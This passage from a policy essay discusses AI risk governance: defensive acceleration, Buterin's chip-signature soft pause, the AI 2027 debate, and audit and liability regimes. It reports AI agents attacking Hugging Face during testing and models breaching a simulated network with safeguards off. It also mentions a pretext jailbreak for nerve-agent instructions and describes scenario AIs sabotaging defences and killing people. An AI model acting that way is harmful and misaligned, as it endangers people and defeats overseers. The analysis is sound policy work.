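The evidence from 2026 is therefore mixed. Defenders used the buffer to find a huge number of flaws, and nothing like a general collapse followed when it ended. But that doesn't prove Glasswing prevented a disaster. The danger may have been smaller than people feared, or criminals may have needed more than two months to make good use of GLM-5.3.

Meanwhile, another buffer has begun. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that had stronger defences than the one Mythos beat in April and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model always failed. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people may be able to download a similarly capable model in the first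 half of 2027, when many maintainers will probably still be working through the flaws from the last buffer.

### Biology

There is less evidence about biology. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or only the internet. The AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

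That result suggests that Toner's buffer for known pathogens may have started somewhat early, at least if the forecast was about novices' hands-on work. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and its models date from mid-2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of these weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

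A developer's assessment is weaker evidence than a trial, because the company is judging its own product and may assign a threshold out of caution. But a good trial takes so long that newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time the results come out. People who want to forecast dangers early will therefore often have to act on developers' assessments.

Acting on a forecast that may be wrong is more acceptable for some measures than for others. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding the monitoring of outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. All of these would help in a natural pandemic, so they wouldn't be wasted if the forecast was wrong. A delay based on a false alarm would mostly keep a useful model from scientists. Each false alarm also makes the next warning easier to ignore, and Lambert points out that people already called open models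 extremely dangerous in 2019 and 2023.

Open models may not take as long to catch up in biology as they have in hacking. UK AISI says its measurements can't show that they will.

### Who pays for resilience

In 2026 AI companies paid for much of the most visible work. Besides the $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security. The credits are free use of its own product, which costs the company less than the list price and may win it customers. The split also looks wrong in hindsight, because most of the money went towards using a model that excels at finding flaws when there were too few people to check and fix them. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers with bug reports, and OpenAI has started a programme called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits.

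Companies are less likely to pay for the rest of Toner's list. For cybersecurity, she suggests new defensive tools, a large effort to train and support the people who run critical infrastructure, and plans for recovering from a major attack. A company can sell a defensive tool, but there is much less money in teaching the staff of a small water utility to change how they work, or in planning how a region would cope without electricity. The people who benefit from this work are scattered, and most will never know it helped them.

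That is a standard reason for governments to pay. Bernardi and colleagues mention two US research agencies that invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to set aside money for adaptation. For comparison, they cite an estimate that 27 percent of climate change spending goes to adaptation and most of the rest to prevention.

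They also give reasons why societies are slow to adapt even when experts understand a danger. Officials, businesses and the public have to share an understanding of the problem, and with smoking, that took decades to produce strong measures. Organizations also need the money and skill to act. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about agencies that can't cooperate is a version of this problem, which AI makes worse by leaving less time. Finally, some measures require several countries to act together.

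Politics also gets in the way. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos, it had briefed senior US officials and offered to help the government evaluate the model. But the administration was then in court, trying to label the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Platformer column, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, it was unclear whether the government was accepting the offer.

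In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The advice was sensible, but a hospital with no money for security staff can't do much with it. Booz Allen wants a binding deadline for critical infrastructure to be ready, which would at least force a decision about who pays. Without public money, most of the cost would fall on the hospitals and utilities that are already furthest behind.

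Restricting access to a model is easier for a government than any of this, and officials can do it in an afternoon. The restriction is also visible, while the attacks prevented by a successful programme of repairs are not. This gives governments a reason to keep delaying the spread of a capability while neglecting the repairs that the delay is meant to allow. In the example above, a government that imposed the 9-month delay but took 27 months instead of 18 to complete the defences would still face 6 months of exposure.

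## Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin wants engineers, charities and companies to improve protective technology faster than dangerous technology improves. His programme, which he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration, doesn't depend on a government to start the work.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) wrote that the "d" in "d/acc" could stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. A person could accept some of these ideas without the others.

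"Differential" refers to differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that create them. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had already argued for this. The order of invention matters because a society that gets fast vaccines before cheap virus design is much safer than one that gets them the other way round. Buterin doesn't expect the profit motive to produce the right order. He argues that solar power became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on it and governments to fund them. His other example, the recovery of the ozone layer, fits his case slightly less well because better inventions weren't enough. The recovery also depended on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricted the chemicals responsible for the damage.

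The "defensive" technologies to speed up are those that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. "Decentralized" means that the protection works without a central operator, and "democratic" means that the people who live with it can inspect it and have a say. A national network of cameras could be defensive without being decentralized or democratic. Buterin also counts vaccine makers' resistance to public scrutiny as a mild form of central control.

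In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong if people drop part of the idea. If they spread technology widely without favouring defence, they face constant danger until somebody takes over as their protector. If they favour defence but let a central authority run it, that authority may itself be the source of the danger. He points to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. If they try to stop technology altogether, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

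### Why cheap defence needs less authority

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. If a hack costs $1,000 to carry out and $100,000 to prevent, offence has the advantage. Buterin thinks this balance shapes politics. People need a strong protector when attack is cheap, and that protector then tends to stay in charge. Small communities can look after themselves when defence is cheap.

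His favourite example is Switzerland, where the cantons have a lot of power and voters settle major questions by referendum. He credits this partly to clever politics and partly to the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. Mountains also helped the hill peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. He calls the open Eurasian steppe the opposite of a political utopia.

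These examples are only suggestive, and Afghanistan, which is also mountainous, is a counterexample. Castles are a better one, and Buterin mentions them as a kind of defence he doesn't want. They were hard to capture, and they helped lords rule the people outside the walls. So easy defence reduces the need for authority only if ordinary people control the defences, which is why his argument requires technology to be "decentralized" as well as "defensive".

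Buterin also draws on his experience advising Gitcoin Grants, which used a funding formula that let donors signal which projects they considered public goods. When some Twitter influencers ended up among the biggest earners, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards, so even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.

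Defensive technology can make the decision unnecessary. If people can get a vaccine quickly, they have less reason to go after those who spread the disease. If they can block scams and check rumours themselves, they have less reason to fight over censorship. This doesn't always work, because some defences need an authority, for example to decide which DNA sequences are too dangerous to sell.

### Four kinds of defence

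Buterin sorts defences into four kinds. Physical defence deals with large things such as power supplies, and biological defence deals with small ones such as viruses. In the digital world, he distinguishes cyber defence from information defence by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can agree when somebody empties an online wallet, but often can't when somebody posts a misleading political claim.

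For physical defence, he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. One of his examples is Starlink, which kept much of Ukraine online during the Russian invasion. A small dish connects directly to satellites, so it still works after an army has destroyed the local cables and masts. *Beyond Defensive Technology* uses Starlink as an example of moving a system to a less hostile place. Another example is going back to paper, which can't be hacked. But Starlink is not decentralized, because one company runs it and can cut people off.

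One of his biological defences is far-UVC light, which has a wavelength that damages viruses in the air but barely penetrates human skin. Lamps that emit it can protect a room even if nobody knows which virus is in it, and nobody has to wear a mask or obey an order.

For cyber defence he emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a government signs the data in a digital passport, and the holder's phone can use that signature to prove that the holder is a citizen of that country. A website can check the proof without learning who the holder is, so it can keep out bots without collecting names that a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

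His example of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of Twitter (now X) write corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a large group on one side can't get a note displayed just by voting for it, and no official has to decide what is true.

### Whether a technology stays defensive

Buterin admits that people will disagree about whether some technologies are defensive, and that one technology may play different roles at different times. He compares "defensive" to "freedom", which remains a useful word even though people argue about whether taxes reduce freedom.

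Tools for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a tool can find 90 of them. If the developer runs it first and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing, but if the developer never runs it, the attacker can find all 90. An attacker with a better tool might still find the remaining ten. The tool therefore helps defence when developers use it before attackers do and can fix what it finds, which is why Buterin wants them to check code automatically before every release.

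The same approach can be dangerous outside software. The pseudonymous Random Developer (2025) points out in *Random Developer's Shortform* that security researchers normally tell whoever can fix a flaw, and go public if that person does nothing. This has mostly worked well, but it depends on the flaw being fixable, and many weaknesses in the physical world can't be fixed or are very expensive to reduce. If an AI found a new weakness in the human immune system, attackers could use it immediately, while defenders might need years to respond.

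Military drones are harder to classify. Ukraine has used cheap drones to destroy Russian tanks, and Russia has used drones to attack Ukrainian cities. Drones can help a small country resist a large one, but they can also help a ruler who no longer trusts human soldiers. In 2023 Buterin accepted that American military technology was helping to defend Ukraine, but he thought treating it as good in general meant betting on how America would behave in the future.

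Air filters and backup generators are more reliably defensive because they are of little use to an attacker. Vaccines are nearly as reliable, though a state planning a biological attack would want one to protect its own people. That advantage disappears if everyone can make the vaccine, so openness can keep a defensive technology from favoring attackers. With flaw-finding tools, openness helps both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on who acts faster.

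Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. This is true when an attacker has to get past both, for example if a terrorist has to hack a laboratory to make a virus. But if the terrorist already has the virus, perfectly secure computers won't stop it spreading.

### Money and results

In 2021, a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu paid for two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Buterin says Balvi requires its projects to be open source. It has backed research on far-UVC light, air-quality monitoring in several countries, vaccine projects such as PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, created a defensive acceleration programme. According to 80,000 Hours, participants got a stipend and the chance of a $250,000 investment.

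Most results so far are about activity and use. Thousands of people used Zupass, an app based on zero-knowledge proofs, for tickets at an Ethereum conference in 2023. In his 2025 essay, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and wider recognition that indoor air matters, but neither shows how many infections the work prevented. The best figures for defensive technology come from Project Glasswing, but it relied on one company's private model, so it supports the case for defensive technology much more than the case for decentralization.

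Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. Companies usually make money by controlling something, and d/acc tries to leave nobody in control, so he thinks many of these projects need a new source of funding. Popular votes on what to fund tend to favour famous projects over the obscure software that everyone relies on. People are also bad at valuing things. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them.

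His proposed solution is deep funding, a scheme in which jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models extend these judgements to thousands of other projects, and the scheme gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. Deep funding could direct money to overworked open-source maintainers, but it only divides money that somebody has already given.

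### A pause button for AI chips

By January 2025, Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people in AI safety. They said his plan might work over half a century, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If so, speeding up good technology wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to slow down the dangerous kind.

He replied by asking which rules he would support if the risk was high and time was short. He preferred legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He calls this a soft pause, and one version would work as follows:

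- Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week.
- Three major international bodies would issue the signatures, and at least one of them would have no military ties.
- The signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not authorize one data centre without authorizing all of them.
- Consumer hardware would be exempt, and inspectors would check compliance at random.

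The bodies would keep signing until near-superintelligent AI showed signs of causing a catastrophe. If one signature were missing, most of the world's AI hardware would stop. Buterin thinks a year of emergency preparation could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. If training costs fall tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's best estimate suggests, better methods would take one to two years to make up for a 90 to 99 percent cut in computing power. It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers would have less computing power for finding those methods.

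This is central control in the ordinary sense, since any one of three organizations could stop most of the world's advanced AI. Buterin distinguishes it from other kinds because the limits under a soft pause would apply to everyone equally. Export controls, by contrast, assume that only one side deserves trust, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. The limits under a soft pause would also be hard for militaries to escape. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

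The three bodies could stop AI but could not keep it for themselves or sell permission to a favourite company. But any one of them could still exploit its veto over everyone by refusing to sign until it got some unrelated concession. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent this, but it would also let two bodies keep the machines running when the third had good reason to stop them.

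Hidden hardware would also matter much more during a pause. A government with 2 percent of the world's AI chips outside the scheme would hardly matter in normal times, but it might lead the world once everyone else had stopped. Because the pause would apply to everyone equally, it would also stop people from using the same machines to repair software or design vaccines. It would therefore lose the main benefit of a delay that slows dangerous work more than defensive work.

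Buterin calls the soft pause a stopgap because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause also works only if nobody can forge the signatures. In October 2026, he warned that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital money and private messages (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By December, US agencies and eight large technology companies were urging people to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). New signature methods might solve the problem, but they would have to be in the chips before the pause was needed, and chips already installed in data centres may be hard to update.

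### The reply to AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* has a bad ending in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, never discovers that its AI is misaligned. By mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls much of the world. It spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

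Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than in the scenario but accepts the timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gets almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In such a world, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by 2030.

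He gives rough numbers for an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system another 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles can infect about 15 people in a population with no immunity, and an 18-fold cut would bring that down to about 0.8.

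This assumes everybody has all three protections. If a measure that cuts transmission *k*-fold reaches only a share *c* of people, transmission falls to 1 − *c* + *c*/*k* of what it was. The table multiplies together the figures for the three measures, assuming people mix evenly and each measure misses people at random.

| Share reached by each measure | Total reduction | New infections per case, starting from 15 | Starting from 3 |
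|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 7-fold | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Half coverage would nearly stop a virus that spreads about as easily as the first strain of Covid. But if somebody engineered a virus as contagious as measles, even 90 percent coverage would not be enough. The places without protection would probably be poor and crowded, so the results would be worse than the table suggests. The idea could therefore save a huge number of lives in an ordinary pandemic and still fail against a determined attacker.

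Buterin hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. He concedes that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules).

He is more confident about software. He expects developers with very capable tools to find nearly all the dangerous flaws before releasing their code. If superintelligent AI can't write secure software for critical systems, he says, people should reconsider how powerful it is. His main evidence, a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, is fairly weak because it comes from a survey he had an AI model compile. He wants people to counter super-persuasion with an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks links and rumours on the user's phone.

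MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such tools will arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by other chatbots. Before the problem appeared, nobody had enough reason to pay for the defence. Project Glasswing was a partial exception.

The researcher Abram Demski raised a bigger objection. Every leading AI in the scenario is misaligned, and these same AIs would be designing the filters and security tools, so they could do the work badly whenever good work would get in their way. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought OpenBrain's staff might catch them by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and comparing its answer with a separate list from human experts. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage.

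Kokotajlo answered that he expects OpenBrain's employees to have the same trouble judging their AI that the public has judging OpenAI. The public doesn't want OpenAI to have enormous unaccountable power, and experts could list many reforms that would help prevent it. When the company doesn't adopt the best of them, most people don't conclude that it is evil, because they can't agree on which reforms it obviously ought to adopt. Davidson's test is still worth running, but it can only expose a missing idea if human experts can recognize that idea as good.

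Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a defender can be and still succeed. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI that was six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks six months could be acceptable because a hostile AI would still need years to build factories and robots. If Davidson is right, having several companies makes people safer. But if the companies all train their models in similar ways, they may all make the same mistake, and several misaligned AIs could cooperate against humanity.

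Buterin wants people to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better when available, but points out that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because nobody can live in body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the strongest systems have to be trustworthy.

Buterin's reply weakens the idea that a hostile AI could kill everyone quickly and cleanly, but it is much less effective against an AI that people trust and allow to run their defences. He doesn't use it to argue against slowing AI down. He says it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and he supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for militaries.

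### Against letting a careful company win

In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation published in May 2026, Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom. By November, Buterin was arguing about which companies should build the most powerful AI.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticizes a plan from Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander had argued against asking worried AI employees to resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he calls "Plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly nationalistic plans to win the AI race, since both rely on the good side getting there first.

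According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also warned that if several careful companies followed Plan C, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous, and they would end up in an arms race. He would rather combine open models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

Open models could shrink the lead Buterin fears, but they also shorten the adaptation buffer. In 2025 he wrote that making a model open did not justify speeding up the most advanced AI. That caution matters more since the release of GLM-5.3. He describes his confidence in the November essay as medium, and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

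## Transparency, audits and liability in place of licensing

If people shouldn't count on a careful AI company to stay careful, someone outside it has to find out what it is doing and be able to make it change. Under licensing, an official does this job. Toner, Ball and Buterin would spread the job among employees, researchers, auditors, customers and courts.

Suppose a tester at an AI company notices that a new model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user claims to be writing a safety manual, and her manager wants to release the model on Friday anyway. Without a licensing agency, four things must happen in sequence before the company fixes the fault.

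| Link in the chain | Main instruments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the fault | Open research access, third-party audits | A university team finds it too, or an auditor reads the company's test results |
| That person can report it | Whistleblower protection | The tester tells the state and keeps her job |
| Others can act on the report | Disclosure duties | A customer compares the fault with the company's published safety plan and cancels an order |
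| The developer has reason to fix it | Liability and fines | The company expects to lose in court if somebody exploits the fault |

Criticism can change a company's behavior quickly. When researchers objected to the hidden switch in Fable 5, Anthropic made it visible within two days of the release. But that fix was easy to make, and the people complaining were the company's own users.

Adding more observers strengthens only the first link, noticing the fault. Suppose one auditor has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fault, and each of the other three links holds 80 percent of the time. The company then fixes the fault about 26 percent of the time. With four independent observers, the chance that at least one notices rises to 94 percent, and the chance of a fix rises to 48 percent. More observers couldn't raise that above about 51 percent, because somebody still has to report the fault and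 make the company respond.

### The push for licensing in 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, and Toner's workshops took place in August. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body. Toner writes that the workshops' negative verdict didn't surprise her, but she doesn't give the reasons for it.

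*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes several obstacles to licensing. A licensing agency has to define which models need a licence, and many definitions written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them. It has to decide what counts as safe, although researchers don't fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. It also needs enough money, and even the bureau that enforces America's chip export controls, which often has support from both parties in Congress, has too little funding and outdated computers.

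Ball also objects that a single regulator for a technology that affects everyone would give every threatened profession one place to lobby. Lawyers or doctors, for instance, could ask it to require that a licensed human check any AI output that competes with their work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

A well-funded agency with good tests would overcome some of these obstacles, and Toner was judging only the situation at the time. Something like licensing came anyway, without such an agency or such tests. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published in Hyperdimensional in May 2026, Ball called the White House's informal screening of new models "basically a licensing regime", but one with no basis in law. He considered it much worse than the transparency laws California and New York had passed.

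### What California makes developers disclose

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

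- publish a safety framework, and update it every year, explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects the model's weights;
- publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
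- report serious safety incidents to the state.

California's law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It also protects employees who report dangers. The duty to report on internal use looks especially useful after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, because a report published with the finished model would have come too late.

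SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. A company can write a weak safety framework, follow it, and break no rule. The law doesn't require an outsider to check the company's claims, and it doesn't let the state stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this kind of regulation "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks.

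Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defends the law's transparency requirements as a first step that builds evidence for later rules. This is persuasive for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, but much less so for a first accident that kills a million people. The evidence will also reach the public slowly, because a state office will publish its summary of incidents once a year, starting in 2027. The summary will be anonymized, so it won't help a hospital decide which model to avoid.

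### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would have private organizations check the developers, under government supervision. His 2025 framework works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that are technically competent and independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose to join. Its certifier sets safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
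3. In return, people who suffer harm because a user misused the model can't sue the developer in tort, the area of law that covers most civil claims for injury.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the certifier's standards, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and then all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

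The protection doesn't cover a company's own use of its models. If OpenAI had been a certified developer in July, Hugging Face could still have sued it.

Ball wants this protection because he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to handle misuse of a technology that people can use for almost anything. Fraud victims, similarly, can't sue the phone company. He expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money, and gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. Tort cases are also wasteful, because victims get only about half of the money, compared with 85 percent under the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

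The comparison with phones is imperfect because an AI model can coach a fraudster, which a phone company doesn't do, and an AI company can train its model to refuse. Ball partly accepts this, saying that developers have to bear some of the cost of the harm their models enable. He expects certifiers to make them more careful.

Ball took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several certifiers could try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor companies, and some could specialize in open-weight models. Ball had a stake in the idea, since he was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification.

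Because joining is optional, the least careful company can stay out and risk being sued. An essay in The Dispatch points out that the scheme therefore depends on companies continuing to fear liability, so any reform that made the law fairer would give them less reason to join. It also warns that governments which leave oversight to private bodies will have less reason to understand AI themselves. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the proposal but thinks it has limits once AI becomes a matter of national security, since the threat of lawsuits would do little to restrain a secret government project.

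### Whether private certifiers stay strict

A company that chooses and pays its own certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Victor Bennett and colleagues found this pattern in a 2013 study of vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, presumably because drivers who failed could take their business elsewhere.

Under Ball's proposal, if one client of a lax certifier causes a major harm and the certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful clients therefore have a reason to go elsewhere. This could work with five certifiers of similar size, but if one certified most of the industry, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence, because that would expose all its clients to lawsuits at once. Accounting has had this problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for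 Enron, only four giant accounting firms were left. In 2005 prosecutors made a deal with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared that criminal charges would destroy it.

A better safeguard is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported falsely that pollution was within the legal limits. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

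This is encouraging for private auditing but a problem for Ball's proposal, in which certifiers compete for clients. He suggests limits on staff with ties to the industry, which would reduce bias but wouldn't stop a company from leaving a strict certifier. Private testing can also be strict when those who pay for accidents support it. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, because they had to pay when buildings burned down. Ball's framework would weaken that incentive, because an insurer that never has to pay for the misuse of a certified model has little reason to demand strict certification.

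### Buterin on who should pay

Unlike Ball, who wants less liability, Buterin wants more. In his 2025 essay on d/acc, he starts with liability for users, because they decide what an AI does. He argues that if users have to pay for harm, they will prefer AI that does what they ask over AI that acts on its own. Liability for users also gives developers less reason to spy on customers or keep their models closed.

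But many users have little money, and some are anonymous, so Buterin would extend liability to deployers, who offer a model as a service, and to developers. He thinks a company that keeps control of its model should have to use some of that control to protect other people. Someone who publishes an open model keeps much less control and so would have a smaller duty.

He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. A cloud company could probably handle that liability, but a small hospital would face lawsuits on top of the harm from the takeover itself.

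No form of liability can compensate for mass death. Ball joked about suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic, but suing an AI company would be only a slightly better remedy. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that each life is valued at $10 million. The expected harm is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on prevention, when spending up to $100 billion would be worthwhile.

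Ball made a similar concession in May 2026, writing in Hyperdimensional that liability often handles catastrophic risks badly and that these risks often call for deliberate regulation. As a partial fix, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should make the company pay extra for the larger risk it took. This would punish the company while there was still time to change its behaviour, but only if a small accident came before the catastrophe.

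### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require outside checks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes its three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
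| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which would fix the main weakness of SB 53. To pass, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits or the risk.

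Some provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fit the evidence from Gujarat. A company can't make a verifier's pay depend on the result. The verifier sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and officials can order another assessment to check its findings. But companies still choose and pay their verifiers. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

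The bill reverses much of Ball's bargain. Developers would have to take part and would get no protection from lawsuits in return. Instead, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That could attract organizations that would otherwise refuse such a risky job, but the verifiers' main reason to be strict would then be the fear of losing their licence.

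Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take about 10²⁵ a year later, and a new company could reach it without coming under the law. The bill therefore targets frontier models. It could give early warning of a dangerous ability, but would do little to govern that ability once developers could reach it with less computing power than the threshold.

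The FRONTIER Act was not close to becoming law in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that month that none of them had reached the House floor. OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act by then, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

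Outside evaluators were already at work without a licensing regime. After the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research got the job of examining what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht sees groups like these as the largest concentration of expertise outside the AI companies. He hopes they will become better at testing than the intelligence agencies, so that the agencies can no longer claim to be the only ones competent to do it. The evaluators' access still depends mostly on the companies' consent. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* objects that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was likewise voluntary and doesn't bind the next laboratory.

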